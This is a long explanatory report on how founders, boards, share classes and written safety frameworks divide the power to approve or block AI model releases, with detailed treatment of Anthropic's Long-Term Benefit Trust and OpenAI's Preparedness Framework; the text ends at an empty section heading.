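# Founder influence over safety decisions at young AI labs: budgets, vetoes and boards

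## What safety decision rights are and how a young AI lab is governed

Companies that build advanced AI models must repeatedly decide whether a new model is safe enough to train further, use in-house or release. The dangers they weigh include help with biological weapons, automated cyberattacks and models that act outside their operators' control. At a young lab, a founder often makes the final decision. A young lab is an AI developer that its founders still lead, or one that still runs on the control terms they set. The term covers a twenty-person start-up as well as OpenAI and Anthropic, the makers of ChatGPT and Claude. That founder commonly also sets the safety team's budget, appoints its head and strongly influences who sits on the board. Whether anyone can stop the founder depends on how the company has divided its decision rights, meaning the recognised powers to propose, advise on,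 approve, block or reverse a decision.

### One release at a lab of sixty people

A hypothetical lab has 60 employees, two founders and a safety team of four. It has just finished training a model that writes software. The safety team has the model attack twenty practice computer systems, and it breaks into seven. The previous model broke into two. The lab's own written rules require it to add safeguards before giving customers access to any model that breaks into more than five systems, but they don't specify how good the safeguards must be.

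The head of product has proposed a launch for Thursday of the following week, and a large customer is waiting. The safety lead writes a memo recommending a three-week delay, long enough to build a filter for requests for attack code and test whether users can get round it. On Wednesday the chief executive, one of the two founders, reads the memo, talks to both of them and makes the go/no-go decision, which is to launch on time with a cruder filter that the engineers can finish in a week. The safety lead objects that nobody will have tested it. The chief executive accepts the residual risk (the risk that remains once the safeguards are in place) and goes ahead. A decision by a higher authority to proceed against a safety objection is called an override.

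The engineers switch the model on. For a month the safety lead reads samples of user traffic for signs of misuse and reports to the chief executive, who gives the board one paragraph about it at the next quarterly meeting.

In this case, the chief executive alone approved the release, accepted the risk on behalf of people outside the company, and then received the only full account of how it went. The decision may have been right, and nobody behaved badly.

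### Managing a decision and controlling it

The standard way to break down such a decision comes from the economists Fama and Jensen's *Separation of Ownership and Control* (1983), which divides the decision process into four steps. Initiation is making proposals, and ratification is choosing which ones go ahead. Implementation is carrying them out. Monitoring is measuring how well the people involved performed and rewarding them accordingly. Initiation and implementation make up decision management, while ratification and monitoring make up decision control.

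At the invented lab, the head of product and the engineers manage the release, and the chief executive controls it. Advice is not one of the four steps, so the safety lead's memo informs ratification but gives the safety lead no share in it. The safety lead does some monitoring, but reports the results to the person whose decision is being monitored.

Control is separate from management, in Fama and Jensen's sense, when no individual has exclusive rights to both over the same decision. The invented lab formally meets this condition, but it would not meet it in practice if the chief executive had picked the launch date and the head of product had merely written it up, which could easily happen in a company of sixty people.

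Fama and Jensen argued that in a small firm where one or two people hold the knowledge that matters, it is efficient to let those people both manage and control the firm, provided that they also own most of it. An owner who decides badly loses his or her own money. This is the classic economic case for leaving a founder alone, but it fits an AI lab poorly. Fama and Jensen predicted that once outsiders put venture money into a small entrepreneurial firm, the firm would find ways to separate management from control. They also observed that a small organisation can be complex. Their example was the research university, where many different people hold knowledge that is hard to pass on. A lab in which four employees understand what seven break-ins out of twenty mean is more like that university than like a small firm run by its owner.

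Their theory concerns the protection of investors, so it does not address harm to people outside the company. If a stranger uses a lab's model to shut down a hospital's computers, most of the loss falls on the hospital and its patients. A founder's shareholding gives the founder a reason to avoid losses to the company, but a much weaker reason to avoid losses to everyone else, which safety decisions are mostly about.

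### Formal and real authority

The person with the right to decide does not always control the decision. In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, Aghion and Tirole (1997) distinguished formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. They built a mathematical model of how someone can have formal authority without real authority.

A boss and a subordinate face several possible projects, and at first neither knows what any of them would yield. The boss finds out with probability E, the subordinate with probability e. An informed boss picks her favourite project, which earns her a profit B. If only the subordinate is informed, he proposes his own favourite and she approves it, since choosing blind could turn out worse. His favourite earns her on average only a fraction α of B, where α measures how closely their aims agree. Her expected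 payoff is therefore

EB + (1 − E)eαB − g(E),

where g(E) is the cost of the time she spends informing herself. Suppose that E is 0.2 and e is 0.8. The boss then decides from her own knowledge in 20 cases out of 100. In 64 cases the subordinate's proposal goes through, and in the remaining 16 neither knows enough and nothing happens. She holds formal authority in all 100 cases, and he holds real authority in 64.

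A safety lead can in practice make decisions that formally belong to the chief executive. This happens when the chief executive cannot interpret the test results and trusts the safety lead, who can. A chief executive who believes that the safety lead would delay every release stops deferring, however well informed the safety lead is. The safety lead also competes for deference with the head of product, who knows more about customers than the chief executive does.

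Time pressure also shifts real authority to subordinates. In Aghion and Tirole's model, a boss with too many subordinates or too little time investigates less and approves more of the proposals she receives. At a lab with a launch date, those are proposals to launch. The model also assumes that no project goes ahead when nobody knows anything about the options. But at a lab that has promised a customer a date, the AI model ships unless someone acts to stop it. Whether a release or a delay needs approval therefore makes a large practical difference.

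Aghion and Tirole's model offers an argument for giving safety staff a real right to decide, even if they are no wiser than the founder. A subordinate volunteers information that would help his boss investigate only if he gains more from an informed boss than from steering an uninformed one, so he keeps quiet when their aims are far apart. If the boss cannot overrule him, he has nothing to lose by telling her what he knows, and he has more reason to find things out. But the boss loses control of the choice. Aghion and Tirole doubted that the result about communication would hold in every version of the model, for instance once the subordinate responds to pay, so it is a reason to expect silence in some labs rather than a general law.

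Real authority is hard to measure. One can count how often a boss overrules a subordinate, but Aghion and Tirole warned that this count needs correcting for self-censorship, because people stop proposing what they know will be rejected. If a chief executive has never overridden the safety team, the team may have stopped raising objections.

Someone can also hold a decision right that has little effect in practice. A veto is the power to block a decision until the lab meets a stated condition or a stated body lifts the veto. Suppose the invented lab gives its safety lead a veto over releases. The product team could get around it by calling the next launch a "preview", which the rules do not cover. The test results could arrive the night before a launch, leaving the safety lead little time to review them. The chief executive could also replace the safety lead the day after a veto.

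*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) defines control in a way that excludes such arrangements. Somebody must be able to detect a serious problem, challenge the decision, stop the system and reverse what has happened, and must have something to lose by failing to act. Being able to recommend a stop is not enough. The paper describes much the same failures among independent supervisors placed inside labs: triggers so narrow that they never apply, exceptions that grow until they cover the parts that matter, and a lab that chooses the supervisors and can end their contract. Its test is who can dismiss the person with the power to stop. It also treats that power as unproven until someone has used it or tested it under independent observation, so a careful lab that has never needed to stop a system can still show that it could.

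### Whom the chief executive answers to

The chief executive answers to the board of directors, and the board answers to the shareholders. A start-up's founders usually hold most of the ordinary shares at first. The company then sells preferred shares to venture capital firms, which are funds that buy stakes in young companies. According to *Novel Corporate Governance Structures* (Fan and Nguyen, 2025), these shares carry extra privileges, often including the right to elect one or more directors and to veto certain major corporate actions. The paper also states that investors who control the board can influence budgets and the hiring and firing of senior managers.

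Many American start-ups incorporate in Delaware, so its company law sets the basic rules for how they are governed. Under the Delaware Code's *Directors and Officers* provisions, the board manages the company or directs its management, and the officers hold their posts on terms set by the bylaws or the board. The board can therefore ordinarily dismiss the chief executive. Holders of a majority of the voting shares can remove directors with or without cause, subject to some exceptions. If one class of shares elects a director, removing that director without cause requires a vote of that class. The company's charter can also give a particular director more votes than the others.

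A safety lead who loses an argument with the chief executive can, in principle, appeal to the board, which answers to the shareholders. A founder may be involved at every stage, as chief executive, as a director and as the shareholder with the most votes. Share structures vary a good deal among the leading labs.

Ewens and Malenko (2025), in *Board Dynamics Over the Startup Life Cycle*, traced the boards of 7,780 venture-backed start-ups from 2002 to 2017. At the first financing, boards averaged 3.6 members, and founders and other executives controlled 47% of them. After the second round, the median board had two executives, two investors and one independent director, who could break a tie. By the fourth round, investors controlled 62% of boards. Over the period, however, the balance moved towards founders. After the second round, investors controlled 60% of boards at companies that first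 raised money in 2003, but about 25% at those that first raised money in 2013. Ewens and Malenko connect the change to the growing supply of capital, which gave founders more bargaining power. *Board Dynamics Over Startup Life Cycle*, published by the corporate governance research institute ECGI, gives the extreme case of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, which raised billions of dollars while its founder and chief executive was its only director.

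The independent director in these figures mediates between founders and investors, typically over when to sell the company or whether to replace the chief executive. Nobody on the median board has the job of representing people outside the company, so a lab that wants such a director has to create a seat for that purpose.

The public benefit corporation, a type of for-profit company, goes some way towards this. Its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people affected by the company's conduct and a public purpose written into its charter. Directors of a conventional Delaware company may consider other people's interests only so far as doing so benefits shareholders financially, according to Cooley's *Court Holds Revlon Duties Don't Apply to PBC in Change-of-Control Transaction* (2026). In July 2026 a Delaware court applied the rules for public benefit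 corporations to a student-loan company whose board had let two lenders raise their combined stake from 25% to nearly 85%. The court did not require the directors to get the best price for shareholders, according to the law firm Wachtell Lipton (2026).

Public benefit corporation status allows directors to be cautious but does little to require it. Under the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* provisions, a company's stated purpose does not give its directors a duty to members of the public. Directors meet their duties in balancing profit with other interests if their decision is informed, disinterested and one that at least some person of sound judgment would approve. This standard protects a hasty board about as well as a careful one. Only shareholders with at least 2% of the shares can sue over that balance, though the threshold is lower at some listed companies. Cooley notes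 that companies have not needed a supermajority vote to give up the status since 2020.

Some labs also set their own rules in a frontier safety framework, a published document that lists the model capabilities that worry the lab, the safeguards each one triggers and, in most cases, who decides. METR, a group that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, counted twelve companies with such a document in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Nine of the twelve documents included conditions for halting a release, and eight included conditions for halting development. METR also has a template for smaller developers, *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, which starts with cheap preliminary tests. A lab can usually revise its own framework. METR's *Published company policies* page lists version 3.0 of Anthropic's framework in February 2026 and version 3.3 by May.

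### The case for founder control, and the case against

People who favour founder control tend to argue that if the founder does not have the last word, investors probably will. Rosenbacke and colleagues judge that investors have put a price on speed but not on risk. A founder with enough votes can turn down a lucrative contract or delay releasing a finished model for six months, and nobody can dismiss them for it. Some founders have shown an interest in such restraint. Fan and Nguyen trace the unusual corporate structures of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to concerns about AI safety, though they think these structures created their own conflicts and want the law to require a safety committee on the board. Ewens and Malenko summarise a more general argument from economic theory, that founders know things about the company that get lost when someone else decides, and that they commit more to a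 company they control.

Founders also gain from speed, because their wealth is in the company's shares and their reputation depends on its products. Ma and Shleifer (2025), in *The Invention of Corporate Governance*, list excessive growth among the familiar ways in which managers depart even from their own shareholders' interests. Founders also choose many of the people whose job is to challenge them, including the safety lead. They can be hard to remove even when the board has the formal power to do it. OpenAI's directors dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive in November 2023, and he was back in the job within five days.

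Good intentions may not help much once a lab has committed its money. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite an estimate that Anthropic alone signed agreements for computing power worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026. In September the heads of the largest labs said publicly that progress was too fast and that none of them could slow down on their own. A founder can refuse revenue at a lab with modest bills, but has less freedom to do so with every contract of that size.

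The economic argument for founder control also weakens as a company ages. Ewens and Malenko point out that a founder's personal knowledge matters most while the company is still working out its first idea, and less once it has a product to sell. An AI lab's early models are usually its least dangerous, so the founder's claim to the final say tends to weaken as the risks grow. Most of the start-ups in Ewens and Malenko's data responded to the founder's declining importance by passing control to investors. At a lab with a dangerous model, that would give the final say to investors, who also have no particular reason to put the public first.

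## Who controls the company: founders' votes, board seats and trusts

Whether a founder keeps the final say depends on documents that the company's lawyers usually wrote long before anyone disagreed about a model. Outsiders can get some of these documents. Delaware sells copies of any company's charter, and a company that lists its shares on a stock exchange must also publish many of its private agreements. Anthropic did so on 26 October 2026, when it filed to list on Nasdaq, and it completed the share sale in November.

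### How to find out who is in charge

A company's charter sets out the seats on the board and which shareholders fill each one. In *Anthropic's corporate structure*, the pseudonymous writer loops (2026) examined Anthropic's charter as it stood in early October. Ordinary shareholders elected two of the seven directors: the chief executive, Dario Amodei, and his sister Daniela Amodei, the company's president. Investors with voting preferred shares elected one. The Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), an independent body with no stake in the profits, had the right to elect four.

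Directors have a reason to listen to whoever can remove them, usually the shareholders who chose them. Founders or investors often have to approve whoever fills an "independent" seat, so that director may not be fully independent of them.

A majority of the board can ordinarily dismiss the chief executive, but the right to elect most of the directors doesn't guarantee a majority at the time of a vote. One of the trust's four seats at Anthropic had been empty since May, when Jay Kreps resigned. That left six directors, three of them chosen by the trust. The charter let the chief executive break ties if he was a director and had no conflict of interest, so Amodei could have won a dispute over a release with the support of his sister and the investors' director. He couldn't have broken a tie over his own dismissal, because he would have had a conflict of interest, but a tied motion ordinarily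 fails. The trust's three directors would therefore still have needed a fourth vote to dismiss him, unless he had to abstain.

Control also depends on who can change the company's rules. In Delaware, the board ordinarily proposes a change to the charter and shareholders approve it by a majority of the votes, unless the charter requires more. Holders of a class of shares vote separately on a change that would harm the class's special rights. Shareholders can also act without the board to amend the bylaws, which cover matters such as how the board meets and appoints officers. A founder who controls both the board and the shareholder vote can rewrite nearly every other protection.

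Some of the most important terms are outside the charter. Shareholders may have agreed to elect particular people, or given someone else their votes by proxy. Under an earlier version of Anthropic's charter, certain decisions needed the approval of either 61% of the directors or the investors' director, and those decisions were listed in an unpublished agreement. Rijo (2026) reported in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* that the documents Anthropic filed in October include two irrevocable proxies that let Dario Amodei vote the shares of two charities. At a private lab, a job candidate or new safety lead can at least ask a founder how many votes each director casts and who chose the independent director, and would learn something even from a refusal to answer.

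### Counting the votes

A founder can hold most of the votes with a small fraction of the shares, usually through supervoting shares, which carry more votes than ordinary shares. Suppose a company has 100 shares. The founder owns 10 that carry ten votes each, and other people own 90 that carry one vote each. The founder then has 100 of the 190 votes, or 52.6%.

In general, a founder who owns a fraction f of the shares, with k votes each, holds

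kf / (kf + 1 − f)

of the votes, if every other share has one vote. This is a majority whenever f is greater than 1/(k + 1). At ten votes a share, the founder needs just over 9% of the company. At 100 votes a share, about 1% is enough.

Such a majority can disappear quickly. If the company issues ten more ordinary shares to raise money, the founder has 100 of 200 votes and can no longer win alone. If the founder instead sells five of the original supervoting shares, and they convert to ordinary shares on sale, as is common, the founder keeps 50 of 145 votes (34.5%), which is still enough to block any change that needs a two-thirds majority. An investor or director should therefore recalculate the founder's share of the votes for the next two or three financing rounds, since a founder who controls the lab today may not control it when its models become dangerous.

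Share structures that can give founders extra votes have become common. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports figures from the finance professor Jay Ritter showing that 15 of the 31 technology companies that went public in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of share. Since 1980, technology companies with several classes have beaten comparable shares by about 19 percentage points over their first three years, while those with one class have trailed by 2.4 points. These returns may reassure investors who give up their votes, but they don't show whether founders with extra votes take more care with other people's safety.

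### Anthropic's five classes of share

Anthropic separated votes from ownership more completely than ordinary supervoting shares would. Its *Form S-1* (2026), the registration document for its listing, sets out five classes of shares.

| Class | Main holders | Votes | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders and other ordinary shareholders | One per share, together 49.9% of the general vote | Yes |
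| N | Business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires one | Same as Class A |
| F | Founder LLC, which holds the only share | 50.1% of the general vote | None |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which holds the only share | Elects and removes a majority of the directors | None |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | None |

The general vote covers matters put to all shareholders, including the election of every director the trust doesn't choose and, under Delaware law, most mergers and charter changes. Shareholders don't vote on whether to release a model or how much to spend on safety, so their special share gives the founders no direct say over a release. They influence releases through the directors they elect and, more immediately, through their jobs in the company.

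The members of Founder LLC are seven of Anthropic's founders: Dario and Daniela Amodei, Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Christopher Olah. They decide by majority how to use the Class F vote, so any four of them control it, as Wise (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic IPO Live*. Benjamin Mann, who has worked at Anthropic since January 2021 and is often called a co-founder, is not a member. Even with his sister Daniela's support, Dario Amodei needs two of the other five members to control the vote. Those five could in principle decline to re-elect him as a director.

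If the founders can't reach a majority, Founder LLC casts its votes in the same proportions as the Class A shareholders. The special share lapses once the LLC has had fewer than three of the seven founders as members for 90 days, according to Lichtenberg. As members leave, fewer people are needed for a majority, so with three left, two could control 50.1% of the general vote.

Neither selling shares nor issuing new ones weakens this power. Lichtenberg reported that each founder owned about 240 million Class A shares. He also reported that 846.8 million shares were about 5% of the company, which implies that the seven together own roughly 10%. All have pledged to give away 80% of their Anthropic shares. If they do and nothing else changes, they will own about 2% of the company and still cast 50.1% of the general vote.

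Unlike the owner-managers whom Fama and Jensen had in mind, Anthropic's founders bear only a small part of the company's losses, and will bear less as they give their shares away. But a founder with little to gain from a higher share price may also find it easier to hold back a profitable model. Anthropic wanted the special share partly to insulate its leaders from pressure by outside shareholders, according to two people cited in The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO*. The share protects founders equally whether they resist investors to delay a release or to hurry it.

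Investors without votes still have some influence. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports from the final prospectus that Amazon owned 14.6% of Anthropic after the listing and Google 13.4%, all in non-voting shares. Some of Anthropic's suppliers also finance it, and their contracts specify when it can draw the money. Rijo found that Google can tie $30 billion of funding to revenue targets. Anthropic has committed to spending roughly $900 billion, nearly all on computing, with about $70.7 billion due in the twelve months from the end of September 2026. Under such terms, delaying a release for safety could cost the company financing as well as sales. Zinner notes that the contracts don't prove that any supplier has used its rights to put pressure on Anthropic.

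### How the Long-Term Benefit Trust works

*The Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) explains why Anthropic created the trust. Unlike customers and suppliers, the general public can't bargain with a company over how its business affects them, and Anthropic expected AI's effects on the public to be unusually large. Public benefit corporation status doesn't make directors accountable to the public, so Anthropic created a new kind of shareholder that can vote for directors but has no claim on the profits. Its purpose is to balance shareholders' interests with everyone else's.

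The trust received its power gradually. In 2023 Anthropic promised that the trust would elect a majority of the board within four years, on the theory that a young company works best with few people to consult and needs more checks as its effects on society grow. By February 2026 the trust had the right to fill four of the seven seats, and it kept that right after the listing. Zinner adds that one of the four seats carries an additional approval requirement. Without that approval, the trust has only three directors of its own choosing, the same number as the general vote elects.

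Anthropic's trust has five trustee positions, one of which was vacant when the company filed its final prospectus. The trustees appoint new members by majority vote, after giving notice to a committee of Anthropic's board. They serve one-year terms, which can be renewed without limit. Anthropic's board chose the original five in 2023. Only the chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah of the Clinton Health Access Initiative, was still a trustee in October 2026. The other trustees at that time were Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank, Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the US Federal Reserve, and the Harvard physicist Christopher Stubbs. The trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic, but a trustee who often disagrees with the others still depends on them for reappointment every year.

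According to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026), the filing expressly denies the trustees authority over day-to-day management and strategy. They can advise, and they can elect or remove the directors who oversee the chief executive. In 2023, Anthropic gave the example that the trust could make sure the company's leaders had reason to evaluate future models for catastrophic risks, rather than putting first place in the market above everything else. In other words, the trust would influence releases by choosing directors, without reviewing each release. The company's written procedure gives the release decision to executives, subject to the rules discussed in the next section.

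The trust also has a right to advance notice of certain major actions. In the pre-listing charter, loops found that these included transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else and transferring a majority of the company's shares. Notice gives the trust time to act through its directors but, unlike a veto, doesn't stop the action. In Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, the reporter Theo Francis went further and described the trust as able to block important decisions, under terms that Anthropic had not then disclosed. Four days later the company filed the trust agreement as an exhibit. To find out whether the trust can stop a particular transaction, a director or investor would need to check that agreement and the charter for a right of consent.

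Even if the trust can't block a transaction directly, it can elect a majority of Anthropic's directors. Nasdaq treats Anthropic as a "controlled company" because a single shareholder has that power. This status lets the company opt out of some rules on board independence (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO with $16.3bn in first-half revenue*). Directors elected by the trust may well be independent of management, but public investors can't assume that Nasdaq requires them to be.

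### If the founders and the trust disagree

Suppose Anthropic's chief executive wants to release a model that the trustees think is too dangerous. The trustees can't forbid the release, but they can raise their concerns with the four directors they elect. If those four agree, they can outvote the other three directors and tell the chief executive to wait. But the directors have their own legal duties and may disagree with the trustees. The trustees can replace them if so, but the model may already be out by then. Ordinarily only the trust can remove the directors it elects, so the founders can't remove them to save the release.

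The trust's directors would also have the votes to dismiss the chief executive if all four seats were filled and all four voted the same way. Dario Amodei could keep his board seat, and Founder LLC would keep its 50.1%. The new chief executive would have to run a company whose president and several senior figures had co-founded it with Amodei. A board that remembers Altman's quick return to OpenAI and expects staff to leave with the founder may decide not to use its majority, even if the charter allows it.

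The founders have more power over matters that need a shareholder vote. Founder LLC could block the trust's directors from selling the company or changing its charter, but the founders could not make those changes without the board, where the trust's directors outnumber theirs. For example, if Anthropic wanted to give up its status as a public benefit corporation, the founders could provide the ordinary shareholder majority alone, but the trust's directors could refuse to propose the change. If the founders and the trust agree, no other shareholder can outvote them, because together they can elect every director.

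If the trust opposed the founders, their best option may be to change the trust itself. Anthropic created the trust with "failsafe" provisions, which let a large enough supermajority of shareholders change the trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. Anthropic said that the required supermajority would rise as the trust gained power. The pre-listing charter contained no such mechanism and allowed the trust's special share to become an ordinary one only with the trust's consent, so loops concluded that the failsafe must be in the trust agreement.

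Press reports have put the threshold at 85%. If that means 85% of the general vote, the listing changed who can reach it. Outside shareholders could not reach it without the founders, because all the Class A shares together carry only 49.9% of the vote. The founders would start with 50.1% and need another 34.9 points, or about 70% of the Class A votes, including those on their own Class A shares. At a threshold of 75%, they would need only about half of the Class A votes. The calculation also depends on which shares count: if the agreement gives Class N holders a vote on this question, Amazon's and Google's votes would matter again. Readers can check both the threshold and which shares count in the trust agreement, Exhibit 99.1 to the October filing.

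In routine decisions about whether to release a model, the trust can prevail over the founders only if its seats are full, its directors are united and they learn of the danger in time. Otherwise the founders prevail, because the chief executive decides until the board tells him otherwise. As Aghion and Tirole's work on authority suggests, the trust's formal authority over the board gives it little control if the people who understand the test results all work for the chief executive.

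### Whether the trust is too weak

Long before the listing, *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argued that Anthropic had never shown that the trust could do anything shareholders disliked. It complained mainly that shareholders could apparently overrule or abolish the trust, and that nobody outside the company knew how large a majority they needed. Large investors, perhaps Amazon and Google, might have been able to assemble that majority. The post also quoted the trust's lawyers, who wrote that the company, and groups of shareholders with enough shares, could take legal action to enforce the trust. In the quoted sentence, the lawyers didn't mention members of the public, whose interests the trustees are supposed to weigh.

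The lawyers themselves had called the supermajority rule a safeguard for shareholders against the trustees' own actions. Anthropic argued in defence that a new institution needs some means of correction. It described the trust as an experiment, said it was not ready to offer it as a model for others, and added that things like this rarely come out right on the first try. A trust that nobody could change might protect the public well, or it might leave a company permanently under the control of trustees who appoint their own successors. The defence is reasonable, but it leaves open how high the threshold should be, and for three years outsiders had to take Anthropic's word that it was high enough.

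The listing addressed part of the criticism. Amazon and Google hold non-voting shares, so they can't use the general vote to overrule the trust, and Anthropic has published the trust agreement. A paper that Fortune (2026) described in June judged Anthropic's structure a better model than OpenAI's, in which a non-profit foundation controls the company, though it noted that a supermajority of investors could terminate Anthropic's trust. But the change that weakened the outside investors also strengthened the founders, whom the trust most needs to be able to overrule.

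A less noticed weakness is how slowly the trust has used its powers. It appointed Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, in mid-April 2026. Kreps resigned in May, and the trust had still not replaced him on 7 October. The trust therefore had all four of its directors in place for at most seven weeks of that period, at a company that was preparing one of the largest share sales in history. The trustees may have been looking for the right person, and nothing suggests that anyone obstructed them. But while the seat was empty, the company's chief executive had the casting vote on an evenly split board.

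Outsiders also can't tell how often the trustees have objected to anything. Anthropic now publishes an annual *Public Benefit Report* (2026), which ends with a commentary from the trust. A record of how often the trustees asked the board to reconsider a decision, and how the board responded, would be better evidence of their influence than a commentary in the company's own report. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*, expected the listing to put growing pressure on the arrangement. If it does, such a record would show whether the trustees were resisting it.

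A lab of sixty people can use the same mechanism without the rest of the structure. Its charter can create one special share that has no claim on profits but lets its holder elect and remove one of five directors. That director couldn't stop a release alone, but would see the board's papers and could question the safety lead without going through the chief executive. The founders should decide at the same time who holds the share, how quickly the holder must fill an empty seat and what majority can cancel the arrangement. Setting this up is easiest before the first large investment, when fewer people have to agree.

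### Thinking Machines Lab, xAI and Safe Superintelligence

Other founders have kept control by simpler means. Mira Murati, formerly OpenAI's chief technology officer, founded Thinking Machines Lab in 2025. According to press reports that year, her vote on the board equals those of all the other directors combined, plus one. On a board of five, that gives her five votes out of nine, so she could approve a release even if the other four directors opposed it. Adding independent directors wouldn't change this, because her votes would grow with the board. The same reports said the founding team's shares carry 100 times the ordinary number of votes, and that the team had agreed to let Murati cast them. If those terms still apply, the independent directors can advise her but not outvote her, and investors can't readily replace them with directors who could.

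A deciding board vote protects a founder from dismissal better than the arrangement at Anthropic does. Founder LLC can elect only three of Anthropic's seven directors, and the board could dismiss Amodei. Murati could apparently vote down her own dismissal, unless the company's documents or a court barred her from voting. When a founder has the deciding vote, a safety lead has no one above the founder to appeal to, so any binding limit has to come from outside the board, for example from a contract, a regulator or an investor's funding condition.

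Elon Musk founded xAI in 2023 as a public benefit corporation in Nevada, and it had dropped that status by the following year. Musk merged it with his social network X in 2025, and his rocket company SpaceX acquired the combined business in February 2026. Before that acquisition, xAI had its own investors, who could bargain over their rights in it. Afterwards they held stakes in SpaceX, where Musk also controls most of the votes. The board that can overrule xAI's managers now also oversees rockets and satellites, so it has to divide its attention between dangerous models and the group's other businesses. Once another company owns a lab, a reader can learn little from the lab's own charter about who controls it. The reader also has to find out who controls the parent company and whether it has left any decisions to the lab's managers.

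Safe Superintelligence, which Ilya Sutskever founded with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy in 2024, has disclosed much less. The company has said that its business model protects its safety work from short-term commercial pressure, because it doesn't plan to sell products before it has built a safe superintelligence. With no launch date or waiting customers, it lacks one common reason to overrule a safety team. But it has raised billions of dollars from investors who will eventually want a return, and it has not publicly explained who elects its directors or who could dismiss Sutskever, who became chief executive when Gross left in 2025. Investors can read the charter and the voting agreements, but job candidates would have to ask the company how it is controlled.

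### Why AI founders keep control for longer

In the typical start-up that Ewens and Malenko studied, founders had lost control of the board to investors by the fourth financing round. By contrast, Anthropic's investors elected only one of seven directors after many financing rounds. In 2023 the company had described that seat as a way to represent investors directly on the board "into the future". Since the listing, the seat has been filled by the general vote, which the founders control.

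Thinking Machines and xAI also depart from the older pattern, and look more like an extreme version of the later start-ups in the same study, whose founders kept more control. The best-known AI researchers have been able to choose among investors offering billions of dollars, and have asked for votes as well as money. But a start-up with less famous founders will probably raise money on ordinary venture terms, and after two or three rounds its investors, with one independent director, may be able to decide whether the founder stays.

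The right check on safety decisions depends on which way control of the lab is shifting. If control is passing to investors, a rule that protects the founder's right to delay a release could be the most useful safeguard available. That rule adds nothing at a lab where the founder holds a deciding vote, and the check there should come from someone the founder can't outvote.

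## Who decides on a release under the labs' written rules

OpenAI's frontier safety framework lets its chief executive overrule the safety staff on any release. Under Anthropic's framework, the chief executive shares the decision with a second executive, and in one situation they also need the approval of the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Both companies can rewrite their frameworks. The right to amend a framework matters as much as the right to approve a release, because a founder who can't get their way under the existing rules may still be able to change them.

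### How OpenAI reaches a decision

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three dangerous abilities: helping to make biological or chemical weapons, carrying out cyberattacks, and speeding up AI research. Each has two thresholds. A model that reaches the lower one, High, needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches the upper one, Critical, also needs them during development. The framework deals only with severe harm, which OpenAI defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or economic damage of hundreds of billions of dollars.

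Before a release, staff put the model through automated tests and send the results to the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), a committee of OpenAI leaders from different parts of the company. The SAG can ask for slower and more expensive tests, such as laboratory studies or simulated attacks by experts, before it judges whether the model has crossed a threshold. If it has, staff describe the planned safeguards and the remaining risk in a second report. The SAG can then recommend the release, ask for more evidence that the safeguards work, or recommend stronger safeguards or a more limited release. OpenAI wants these recommendations to be "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible".

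Under Appendix B of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) makes recommendations. "OpenAI Leadership", which means the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates, makes all final decisions, including whether to accept the residual risk and whether to launch. Leadership can also go ahead without the SAG. OpenAI added a sentence to make clear that the SAG cannot "filibuster" a launch by declining to finish its review.

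The chief executive also controls who gives the advice. Leadership appoints the SAG's members for renewable one-year terms and appoints the chair, who makes any final decision the group needs. A chief executive who expects disagreement therefore has to take particular care only in choosing the chair. If another member objects too often, the chief executive can let that member's term expire instead of dismissing them.

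The SAG itself approves the descriptions of how each kind of harm might come about and decides whether the framework covers a doubtful case, such as a major new feature for an old model. At the invented lab of sixty people, such a ruling could stop the product team from avoiding the rules by calling a launch a "preview". OpenAI doesn't explain what happens if its chief executive disagrees with the SAG's decision on coverage.

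Above the chief executive, the board's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) can review decisions and demand reports, and the board may reverse a decision or order a different course. The board can only reverse a decision it knows about, and Appendix B doesn't require the chief executive to tell the committee about an override before the launch or to wait for its answer. After a launch, the board can order the company to withdraw a model that customers reach over the internet, but it can't undo an attack already carried out with the model or recall one whose files anyone can download.

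In its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI promises not to release a model with High capability until its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, but Appendix B gives the chief executive the final judgment on what is sufficient. A launch therefore complies with the framework if the chief executive finds the safeguards good enough, even if the Safety Advisory Group finds them too weak.

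The rule for Critical models leaves less room for judgment because OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. But OpenAI writes the specification itself. The company expected to update the framework before any of its models reached that level. On 18 August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* disclosed early evidence that a coming model, Astra, might be Critical for cyberattacks. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported the same day that a rewrite was under way. Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* designated Astra the company's first Critical model.

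Anyone relying on Appendix B should therefore check whether OpenAI has replaced it. OpenAI still referred readers to the appendix in a second framework, published in May 2026.

### What OpenAI's second framework adds

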